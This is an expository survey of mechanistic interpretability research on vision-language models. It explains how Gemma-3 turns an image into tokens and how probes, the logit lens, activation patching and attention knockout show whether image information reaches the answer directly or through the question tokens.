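# Mechanistic interpretability of reasoning in vision-language models

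## How a vision-language model turns an image into an answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a kitchen table and the question "How many bananas are there?", it might output "two". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how the model computes that answer from the input. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can follow. They borrow the researcher Chris Olah's comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program.

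Mechanistic interpretability requires full access to a model's internal states, so researchers study models whose weights anyone can download, mostly ones with about 2 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It remains unclear how much of what they find also holds for the far larger commercial systems.

### One image through Gemma-3-4B

Gemma-3-4B, which Google DeepMind released in March 2025, is a convenient example because it is small and open, and interpretability researchers have traced its internals. It has an image encoder with 417 million parameters and a language model with about 3.9 billion (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025).

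The encoder accepts only images of 896 by 896 pixels, so the software first resizes the photograph. It then cuts the image into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and the encoder computes a vector for each patch. Next, the model averages neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 by 16 (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Finally, it multiplies each of the 256 averages by a learned matrix to produce an image token, a vector of the width that the language part expects. That width is 2,560 numbers, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). Each image token stands for a region of 56 by 56 pixels.

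An image can lose detail before it reaches the language part. Google DeepMind reports that the fixed resolution can make text unreadable or small objects disappear when a picture is not square or has a high resolution. It offers an option to crop the picture into several squares and encode each one separately. If the bananas disappear during resizing, the wrong count is caused outside the layers that most interpretability work examines.

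A tokeniser splits the question into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, and the model looks up a vector for each. The model then joins the image and text tokens into one sequence and passes it to the decoder, the transformer that produces the answer. Gemma-3-4B's decoder has 34 layers.

At each position in the sequence the decoder maintains a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to it. In notation adapted from Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*:

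h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a(i, l) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and f(i, l) is the contribution of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector at a position equals the starting vector plus every layer's contributions, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed, or to remove that contribution and measure what changes.

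An attention head copies information from some positions to others. For each position, it computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector at every position it can attend to. A softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the head adds the weighted sum of the value vectors to the residual stream. A head at the word "bananas" might put most of its weight on the image tokens that cover the fruit bowl. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, it expands the vector from 2,560 numbers to 10,240, applies a simple non-linear function and projects the result back to 2,560.

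A causal mask stops text tokens from attending to anything later in the sequence. Gemma 3 makes an exception for image tokens, which can attend to one another in both directions. Five of every six layers also limit attention to a span of 1,024 tokens, but one image and a short question fit within it. The question normally comes after the image, and *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that in decoders of this type the image tokens therefore never receive any information from the question. Their vectors are the same whether the user asks about bananas or the colour of the wall, so any processing that depends on the question has to happen at later token positions.

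Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, accordingly divide the sequence into three groups of positions: the image, the question, and the last token of the prompt. To produce its answer, the model multiplies the last token's final vector by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives each entry in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a high-scoring entry becomes the next word of the output. Information about the bananas must therefore travel from the image tokens to the last token within 34 layers, either directly or through the question tokens.

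Some newer models have no separate image encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family in which most sizes keep the encoder, but the 12-billion-parameter version feeds raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels to the decoder through a single matrix. An encoder still seems to help. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) scores models on the text that accompanies an image, and at about 260 image tokens, a Gemma 4 model with an encoder does 0.20 nats (a unit of information) better than the version without one. The two models also differ in size and architecture, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap. Without an encoder, the decoder has to do all the visual processing, so explanations developed on Gemma 3 may not apply.

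### CLIP, and why it sits at the front of larger models

Gemma 3's encoder belongs to a family that began with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. People also call CLIP a vision-language model, but it only scores how well an image and a caption match and doesn't produce text.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, which uses one encoder to turn an image into a vector and another to do the same for a caption. For a batch of N images and their N captions, training takes the dot product of every image vector with every caption vector, then adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score high and mismatched pairs score low. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes the task as finding the text that belongs to an image among 32,768 candidates. To sort dogs from cats, a user compares an image's scores for "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of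 a cat". Gemma 3 uses a variant called SigLIP, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), which replaces the comparison across the whole batch with a separate yes-or-no decision about each pair.

A matching score works poorly for the banana question. One would have to give CLIP a list of captions with different numbers, and OpenAI found it only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects. Larger models don't use the score. They use the vectors that the image encoder computes for each patch, which training on captions has organised around things people describe in words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, connected CLIP's image encoder to an existing language model, Vicuna, with one trainable matrix.

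In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues disabled parts of the attention inside three CLIP-based models and concluded that CLIP's vectors already carry meaning in a form the decoder can use directly. They also found that the decoder can make up for some of the encoder's weaknesses. Recognition therefore continues in the decoder, and an account of how a model answers has to include what the decoder does to the image tokens.

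### What counts as reasoning, and as an explanation of it

In most of this research, "reasoning" refers to fairly simple tasks. Nikankin and colleagues use five: counting objects of one kind, completing a sum written in the image, naming the colour of an object from its position in a scene, recalling a fact about a pictured person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. They keep only prompts with a one-word answer, so an experiment can compare the model's scores for the right word and a wrong one. Even the landmark question involves two steps, identifying the building from the pixels and then recalling its country. The term also covers cases where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

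The most familiar way to explain such an answer is a heat map, a copy of the image with bright areas where, for example, attention weights are high. Many different computations would produce a bright area over the bananas. The model may have counted two bananas, or it may have recognised a fruit bowl and output the number that most often accompanies fruit bowls in its training data. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, document a disconnect between visual attention and correct answers in several model families, including Gemma. The models hold reliable evidence internally but underuse it.

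A mechanistic explanation would supply the steps that a heat map leaves out by identifying the heads that carry information from the part of the image showing the bananas, the layer at which something like a number first forms, and the components that turn this number into the word "two". It would also make predictions. For example, if a particular head carries the count, changing that head's output should change the answer to this question but not the answer about the wall.

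### Probes, the logit lens and the problem of use

A linear probe is the simplest test of whether a vector contains a given piece of information. Researchers run the model on many labelled images, record the vector h at some layer, and fit a classifier of the form w·h + b to predict the labels from the recorded vectors. This doesn't alter the model. If the classifier predicts the labels of new images correctly, the vector contains the information in a form that a single weighted sum can extract.

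Some vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 failed at visual tasks even though probes could recover the answers from their image encoders. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on elementary geometry, such as counting the points where the lines in a chart cross, and they did badly. Yet linear probes on the image encoders of two small open models solved the line task and a task about two circles with at least 99.47% accuracy. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six visual tasks, on which models often answered at chance level. Fu and colleagues also probed the visual vectors at every layer and got about the same accuracy as from the image encoder alone, which largely rules out the loss of visual information inside the decoder as the cause.

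Vision-language models may struggle with things they have no word for. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) had models match corresponding items across images and found that they did far better with familiar, nameable entities than with unfamiliar ones, even when the vectors held enough information to match both.

A successful probe does not show that any later head or MLP layer uses the information. Researchers train the weights w separately from the model, which may have no component that picks out the same direction. The information may also be present when a probe fails, but in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

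The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector h(i, l) by the unembedding matrix, as though the vector came from the final layer, and returns a ranking of the vocabulary. It needs no training. Neo and colleagues applied it to the image tokens of LLaVA 1.5. The vectors do not correspond to words when they enter the decoder, but over the layers they move towards words for what the image shows. This happens even though the model was not trained to produce words at those positions.

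The logit lens also misses a good deal because it can return only single vocabulary entries, often fragments of words, and compares every layer with the final layer's output. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compared image tokens with stored vectors of words in context, taken from about three million captions and several layers. Averaged over 15 models, GPT-5 judged 68% of image tokens interpretable with this method, against 24% with the logit lens. Its judgments agreed substantially, though not perfectly, with those of human raters. An image token that yields nonsense under the logit lens may therefore still be meaningful.

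Veikherman and colleagues combined the two tools to estimate how often a wrong answer comes from unused evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in some 6,000 photographs. For each image token, they recorded how high the logit lens ranked the right word relative to its rivals at each layer, then trained a classifier on these rankings. This classifier and a second probe for the object itself together detected the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

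They treat the probe as a proxy because it may respond to a spurious cue or miss evidence that is present. To allow for false positives, they added noise to the object and measured how often the probe then output "absent". If the probe outputs "absent" at least as often when evidence is truly missing as it did with the noise, then unused evidence accounts for at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors and 61.0% of Qwen's. This assumption is reasonable, but nobody can check it directly.

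Even a perfect probe would show only that the vector correlates with the content of the image. Causal evidence requires changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on the answer. Veikherman and colleagues took a step toward this by increasing the model's attention to the region of the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the supposedly recoverable errors stayed wrong, so too little attention to the right region can't be the only cause.

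In a more direct experiment, Neo and colleagues replaced the image tokens covering an object, and their immediate neighbours, with an average image token. This changed about 33 of LLaVA 1.5's 576 image tokens on average, and it removed the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing a similar number of randomly chosen tokens had less effect. The model evidently depends on the object's tokens for its output, which a probe could not have shown. To learn how the model gets from those tokens to the word, researchers need finer interventions, such as activation patching, which swaps in internal states from a run on another image. They also need to search for circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a task.

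The remaining questions are how the model computes its answer from the image and whether knowing the computation would let anyone guarantee the model's behaviour, for example that no slight change to the photograph will turn "two" into "three". Experiments alone cannot settle the second question because they cover only the images tested, which numbered 4,318 in Neo and colleagues' study. A guarantee of this kind, called a certificate, is a proof that covers every image within a stated distance of the original.

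## Activation patching with images

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information that a vector contains, which probes alone do not show. Researchers choose two inputs with different answers, for example an image of a red cube and an otherwise identical image of a blue cube, each with the question "What colour is the cube?" They run the model on the red cube and store its internal states, then run it on the blue cube and record the answer. In a third run, again on the blue cube, they replace one internal state with the corresponding state from the red run and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer moves towards "red", the replaced state carried information about the colour and later layers used it. By convention, the red run is called "clean" and the blue run "corrupted", although neither image is degraded.

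Patching can overwrite the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of a single attention head or MLP layer, or one neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller parts once it is clear which layers and positions matter. They suggest ending with path patching, which lets the change reach only one chosen later component and so can distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that works through another head.

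### Measuring the effect of a patch

The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it as follows:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the red cube gives a logit difference of +4 and the blue cube −3. A patch at some layer raises the blue run's logit difference to +1.2. This closes 4.2 of the 7-point gap between the runs, so the patch's effect is 4.2/7 = 0.6. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the red run's value.

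Logit differences suit transformers because every component adds its output to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference between two logits. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking the difference also cancels the effect of any component that raises the logits of all colour words equally.

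Measuring a patch's effect by probability can miss components that work against the right answer. If the corrupted run gives "red" a probability of 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda found this in GPT-2 small, a text-only language model, where the logit difference revealed one attention head known to hurt performance but the probability did not.

The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch can raise it without carrying any information about red. If a patch only damages the blue run, so that "red" and "blue" end up with equal scores, the difference moves from −3 to 0, which counts as an effect of 3/7, or about 0.43. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the two scores separately.

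### Restoring, corrupting and removing

The cube experiment inserts clean states into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse experiment inserts corrupted states into a clean run to test whether the clean states were necessary. Researchers call the first method "denoising" and the second "noising", even when no noise is involved.

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run can give different results from patching corrupted activations into the clean run, even on the same model. Suppose the question is "Is there a red cube?", the clean image shows a red cube, and the corrupted image shows a blue ball. One head detects red, another detects a cube, and the model outputs "yes" only if both do. Restoring only the red signal in the corrupted run leaves the answer at "no" because the shape is still wrong, and restoring only the cube signal does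 the same because the color is still wrong. Corrupting either signal in the clean run, however, changes "yes" to "no", so patching in this direction identifies both heads.

When signals are redundant, restoring one can be enough to produce the answer, even though corrupting one doesn't change it. Suppose the question is "Is there an animal?" and the clean image contains a dog and a cat. Restoring either animal's signal in a run on an empty room produces "yes", but corrupting only one of them in the clean run leaves the answer intact.

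When patching is used to restore an answer, a state copied from a late layer of the clean run can be enough by itself, even if the model needed a long chain of earlier steps to produce that answer, because the state already reflects everything the earlier layers did. Two 2026 studies of conflicts between image and memory differ in the direction they patch. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches in both directions, while *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) inserts states from an edited image into the run on the original. The second paper notes that such a result can be read as showing that the edited state suffices to reproduce the effect of the edit or, equivalently, that the original state was necessary for the original answer.

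Ablation removes a component's contribution, while patching tests what the component carries about a chosen contrast. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the average over a dataset. Counterfactual ablation uses the component's output on another input, which is the same as corrupting a clean run. Zero is arbitrary because a component may never output values near zero in normal use. Zeroing a head also removes everything it does, so the answer may change because the model can no longer parse the question. Patching between two cubes changes only what differs between them.

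Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put swapping, zero ablation and mean ablation on one scale, where +1 is the component's value on the original input, −1 is its value on the partner input, and 0 is the midpoint. For example, if a hypothetical neuron has the value 5 on the red cube and 1 on the blue cube, the midpoint is 3. Swapping in the blue value is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −1.5, a larger shift than the blue cube would cause. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 4, mean ablation is a dose of only +0.5 and leaves half of the colour signal in place. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron could therefore disagree about its importance because they applied different doses.

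### Why images are harder to patch

Matched pairs are easy to build in text, for example by replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Images have no equivalent of swapping a word, so early work corrupted them by adding random noise to their vector representations. The model never received such inputs in training, and its components may malfunction in ways unrelated to the missing information.

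Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" using certain heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. On intact sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Swapping names made the heads attend just as strongly to the other name. Adding noise split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, so it disrupted the copying as well as removing the clue about which name to copy. In a separate test of factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapped words did. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and claim only that results obtained with noise could be illusory.

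Another difficulty is that one object covers many image tokens, as in Neo and colleagues' experiment, so patching a single token may do little. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed nine models a blue banana and inserted hidden states from a run on a yellow banana. Patching only the last token, the standard method for text, switched the answer to "yellow" in 0–1% of cases, whereas patching all positions switched it in 60–84%. In most models, the image tokens alone accounted for nearly all of this effect.

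They conclude that visual information is spread over many image tokens. This is plausible, but the low figure for the last token must also depend on the layer they chose. The last token's final vector determines the answer, so patching it at the final layer would have made the answer "yellow".

The effect of patching a group of tokens together may not equal the sum of the effects of patching each one alone. Zhang and Nanda saw this with layers in a text model, where patching several neighbouring layers together typically produced a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

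We also can't infer what a token's vector contains from the token's position in the image. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision transformer (a transformer that processes only images) trained to count objects. The experimenters took the middle-layer vector of object A from an image containing A and B, and inserted it at the same position in an image containing only A. The model's count rose from 1 to 2. Object A looked the same in both images, so its vector must have contained information about the rest of the scene.

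Two photographs also rarely match position by position. The token that covers a banana in one may cover a tablecloth in the other, so swapping it changes much more than the fruit. *Believing Is Seeing* avoids the problem by editing a copy of the same image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) draws coloured shapes in fixed places and, for questions about left and right, flips photographs horizontally. Studies of counting use images of dots for similar reasons. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* keeps the image fixed and changes only the prompt. Researchers can also patch only at text positions, which line up whenever the two runs share a question.

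### From noise to image pairs

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey et al., 2023) introduced the first tool of this kind for a vision-language model. It adapted causal tracing, a noise-based method that other researchers had developed to study facts in text models, to BLIP, a model from 2022. BLIP's question encoder processes the text and draws on the image through cross-attention, in which the queries come from text positions and the keys and values from image patches. Image and text tokens therefore do not share one sequence. A separate decoder then produces the answer.

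Palit and colleagues corrupted all 577 of the image's patch vectors with noise, restored the state at one layer and one text position at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. They used questions about colour, which BLIP answered correctly 80% of the time. On average over 200 examples, restoring the state had a sizeable effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the answer decoder. They suggested that BLIP might make no use of the image until the end, or that the final layers might override whatever came before. They couldn't tell which was right, and the noise itself might instead have produced the pattern.

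Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, used pairs of real images instead of noise. The images in each pair differ in one meaningful respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They named the method NOTICE and applied it to BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B on three tasks. SVO-Probes varies the subject, verb or object of a scene, MIT-States varies the state of an object (such as a modern or an ancient building), and a set of small grey photographs of faces varies the emotion. Each question offers two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" To corrupt the text instead of the image, they replaced both options with wrong ones that have the same number of tokens.

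On BLIP, the result depended on the type of corruption. With noise, only the last MLP layers seemed to matter, much as Palit and colleagues had found, but with image pairs the middle layers stood out. Golovanevsky and colleagues also made pairs by using the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint one element of a photograph, and the results closely resembled those from the curated pairs. They prefer image pairs to noise partly because the pattern agrees with text corruption and with earlier work on language models. That agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows independently which layers of BLIP should matter.

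They then patched attention heads one at a time and looked for heads whose effect on the logit difference was more than two standard deviations above the average in every task. BLIP had three. Their attention maps suggested three roles:

- Head 0 in layer 3 performs "object detection": it links a word to the matching part of the image, and on faces it links the emotion to the mouth. It was the only one of the three that mattered under both image and text corruption.
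- Head 3 in layer 5 performs "object suppression", which means that it attends away from the object named by the word. It stood out only when the images changed, and on faces it behaved differently, in the same way as the next head.
- Head 11 in layer 0 performs "outlier suppression". A few uninformative patches attract extremely high attention in the average head, and this head spreads its attention over the others. It stood out only when the text changed.

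In LLaVA, patching at the word for the right answer had almost no effect (at most 0.016 in logit difference), while patching at the label that opens the model's turn had an effect of up to 0.4. These are raw logit changes, so they are not comparable to the 0.6 in the cube example. The main text lists seven heads that matter for both kinds of corruption, while the appendix counts six, and all of them reportedly perform outlier suppression. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads link words to image regions and that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

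The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the evidence for the effects. Patching showed that the heads influence the answer, but their labels come from looking at attention maps, which the paper describes as plausible but not necessarily faithful explanations. For LLaVA, it examined attention from only two text positions, so it would have missed heads that match words to image regions elsewhere in the question. Backgrounds also vary within the photographic pairs, so some of the measured difference may come from the backgrounds rather than the puppies and goats.

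The sample is also selective, because the experiments used 500 questions per task that BLIP had answered correctly. BLIP's accuracy was only 16.1% on SVO-Probes, compared with 44.6% on MIT-States and 66.1% on faces. LLaVA scored 40.9%, 67.8% and 79.3% on the same tasks. Scoring required an exact match, including capital letters and verb endings, so some answers were marked wrong for their form rather than for a visual error.

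Patching every head is also slow. A single LLaVA experiment took 90 to 96 hours on one graphics card, so larger searches often use attribution patching, a fast approximation.

### What a large effect licenses

A large effect is evidence that, on inputs like the ones tested, the patched state carries information about the difference between the two inputs and later layers use it. It doesn't show where the model computed that information, since a head that only passes the colour along would have just as large an effect. Patching also misses parts of the model that treat both inputs alike. For example, comparing a red cube with a blue one can't reveal the heads that detect that the question is about colour, even though the model needs them to answer. Researchers also need to show that patching random components has a smaller effect.

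A small effect is even harder to interpret, because other components can compensate for a missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated the attention layers of a text-only model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. For middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers reversed about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. A layer that normally contributes 2 to the logit would then appear to contribute only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation in several model families, but its size varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the original drop.

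Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the compensation attributed to "backup components" is already present in the intact model, rather than switched on by the ablation. In their account, some components always reduce support for the answer in proportion to the signal from an earlier component. An ablation that weakens this signal also weakens the opposition, so support for the answer falls less than expected. In four text-only models, 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded linearly to changes in the signal's strength, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Nobody has yet shown that this account holds for vision-language models.

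Vision-language models can compensate almost completely when a route they normally use is blocked. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B normally reads the answer from the image tokens when it names an object. When they inserted question-token states from a run on a different object, at least 97% of the model's answers still matched the image. Yet blocking the last token's attention to the image tokens (attention knockout) did not lower accuracy. The question tokens also hold enough visual information to supply the answer. When the researchers replaced the image with noise and inserted the question-token states from the original run, the model named the object correctly for every synthetic image and 82% of photographs. An experimenter who used only noise could have wrongly concluded that the model normally reads the object from the question tokens. Salazar and colleagues therefore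 use matched image pairs to find the route a model normally takes, and use knockouts and noise only to test what it can do without that route.

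## The route from the image to the answer

Information about the image can reach the last token by two routes. On the direct route, attention heads at the last token read the image tokens. On the question-mediated route, the question tokens read the image first, and the last token then reads the question tokens. Salazar and colleagues showed that Qwen3-VL-4B can use either, but earlier studies tended to find only one and disagreed about which.

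### Blocking attention between groups of tokens

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, so researchers can test a route by blocking it. The technique, called attention knockout, adds a mask M to the attention scores before the softmax:

attention weights = softmax(scores + M)

M is −∞ for every pair of positions the researchers want to disconnect and 0 for the other permitted pairs. Suppose a head at the last token puts 0.5 of its attention on the image, 0.3 on the question and 0.2 on the last token itself. Blocking the image sets the first weight to 0, and the softmax rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The rest of the model runs as usual, and the researchers measure the drop in accuracy or in the probability of the right answer.

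Most studies block the connection in a window of neighbouring layers, then slide the window up the decoder to find where the connection matters. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, explains that if only one layer were blocked, information might bypass it through the residual stream.

### Facts, objects and the direct route

In an early study, *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) traced facts about pictured things, such as which city a building is in. They corrupted the question instead of the image, for example by replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal", then copied states from the intact run into the corrupted one. In LLaVA-7B, copying the outputs of MLP layers 1 to 4 did most to restore the answer. In the text-only model inside LLaVA, layers 4 to 7 mattered most on text versions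 of the same questions.

Basu and colleagues also measured how much each image token contributed, through attention, to the words "this building". The largest contributions came from roughly the last 36 of the 576 image tokens, and they suggested that these tokens might summarise the image. Heads in layers 16 and 17 then passed information from those words to the last token of the prompt.

The researchers edited a single early MLP layer to correct LLaVA's answers to about 450 questions it had got wrong. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and it was 0.76 when they reworded the questions. This shows that an early layer is a good place to insert a fact, but the model may not normally keep its facts there. The copying experiment is also ambiguous, because the corruption changed the wording and copying early states may only have restored the original question.

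Neo and colleagues found no sign that LLaVA 1.5 relied on a summary of the image to identify objects. When they replaced an object's own tokens and their neighbours, the object usually disappeared from the description. Replacing 40 random tokens removed it in only 2% of cases. They also tested "register" tokens, which are background tokens with unusually large vectors that hold information about the whole image in some vision transformers. Each image had about three, and replacing them removed the object from 5% of descriptions.

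Neo and colleagues then ran attention knockouts on 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" When they blocked the last token from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours in layers 15 to 24, the model kept 82% of its correct answers. Blocking this attention in all layers reduced that to 67%. The last token therefore gets some object information directly, in the middle to late layers. However, most of the correct answers survived without that connection, and the researchers did not block the route through the question.

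Stopping the last row of image tokens from reading the rest of the image had no effect. The researchers present this as evidence against Basu and colleagues' claim that those tokens hold a summary of the image, but the image encoder could have stored a summary there before the decoder received the tokens. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence, because a summary stored elsewhere should have preserved information about the object.

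### The route through the question

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), after studying four LLaVA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used six types of question about photographs, with an average of 920 examples each. For example, the model had to choose between two materials for a door, or say what a bike and a dog have in common. They kept only questions the model answered correctly, and blocked nine layers at a time.

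In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking the last token from attending to the question lowered the probability of the right answer by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking it from attending to the image had almost no effect, except for a slight one on open questions about an object's attributes. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image caused the largest drops. In layers 0 to 4, this lowered the probability by about 60% on average. A second drop, around layer 10, averaged 21% for four of the six question types and was smaller for the other two.

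Zhang and colleagues then blocked different parts of the image separately. Tokens outside the objects named in the question mattered most in the early layers, and tokens covering those objects mattered most around layer 10. They conclude that the question tokens first receive information about the general scene and then about the relevant objects. After that, the logit lens at the last token begins to show the right answer in lower case, with a probability of 20% to 70% depending on the task. Later layers change it to the capitalised form that the model outputs.

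*What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked generated tokens from attending to the image tokens. The model could still describe the image using what the question tokens had stored, which is further evidence that question tokens can hold a good deal of the image.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure an effect. Zhang and colleagues report relative changes in probability, while Neo and colleagues count correct answers. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9, a 30% drop leaves it at 0.63, and the model still gives the same answer.

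The questions also differ. In three tasks, Salazar and colleagues swapped the question-token states at every layer so that the question tokens supported one answer and the image tokens supported another. The table shows the share of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that matched the one supported by the question tokens.

| Question | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% | 3% |
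| Where is one object relative to another? | 98% | 91% |
| Where in the image is the object? | 0% | 90% |

Patching one layer at a time showed that, in spatial comparisons, the image tokens affect the answer in early layers. The information moves to the question tokens in intermediate layers, and after that, changing the image tokens doesn't affect the answer.

Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model mainly gets attributes from the image tokens and uses the question tokens to find and compare objects. A photograph contains distractors, so the model may have to find the right object before stating that object's position, which would explain the difference in the last row. They have not tested this explanation directly.

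When the prompt listed the allowed answers, information in the question tokens began to affect object naming too, but rewording the question without changing the task did not change the preferred route. The differences between tasks held in Qwen3-VL models with up to 32 billion parameters.

This explains much of the conflict. Neo and colleagues asked open questions about what an object was, and the direct route dominates for such questions. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list two options, and others require a comparison.

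In LLaVA-1.5-7B, patching suggested that the model names drawn shapes by the direct route. But when Salazar and colleagues blocked the question tokens from reading the image, accuracy fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Blocking the last token from reading the image lowered accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points. These knockout results agree with Zhang and colleagues' results on the same family of models and are hard to reconcile with a purely direct route.

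### The same route in larger models

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, traced safety judgments in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They built 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region. A typical pair shows a traffic light that is red in one image and green in the other, with the question "Can I cross now?" For each model, they took the pairs it judged correctly and patched states from the run on the safe image into the run on the unsafe one.

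In the layers before the verdict reached the last token, patching the edited region restored 34% to 57% of the safe verdict on average, depending on the model. Patching the same number of random image tokens restored at most 2%. In the middle layers, the text after the image carried the verdict, and patching that text restored 59% to 94% at its peak. Patching the last token did almost nothing until 54% to 70% of the way through the decoder, after which it restored more than 90%.

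Knockouts led to the same conclusion. Blocking the last token from attending to any of the image in every layer preserved at least 92% of the gap between the safe and unsafe verdicts. Blocking the text after the image from attending to it preserved only 24% to 56%. The prompt told the models to answer "Yes" or "No", and Salazar and colleagues found that listing the answers can favour the question route, so the direct route could still matter when these models answer open questions.

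The name "question-mediated" may also be too narrow. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' "text after the image" includes the formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, but Salazar and colleagues left these tokens out of their question group. When Salazar and colleagues tested spatial comparisons in photographs, blocking the question from the image lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 35 percentage points, while blocking the last token from the question lowered it by 1.5. They suggest that the information may have passed through the formatting tokens, which they had not blocked.

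Tracing the route also helped to locate a failure. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it still correctly answered a direct question about the hazard, such as whether the light was red. In such cases, the edited region's tokens changed as much as they did in correctly judged pairs, but the tokens of the text after the image moved only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe".

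Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues increased this text's attention to the image tokens that would push it most towards "unsafe". This corrected 32 of 59 such failures, while the same increase in later layers corrected only one. The difference is good evidence that the information has to reach the text before the last token attends to it.

### When image tokens become readable as words

Neo and colleagues also measured at which layer the logit lens can best name an object from its image tokens. In 170 photographs with large objects, the best layer for LLaVA 1.5 was on average about layer 26 of 33, where only 23.7% of the object's tokens gave its name. For Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%, at about layer 25 of 29. These percentages exclude tokens that gave more specific words, such as those on a patterned sweater that gave "diam", presumably the start of "diamond". Veikherman and colleagues saw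 a similar progression for a plate, whose tokens gave "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on.

Image tokens don't always become more readable in deeper layers. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that image tokens in late layers often decode to commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component that these tokens share with text, the same positions decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

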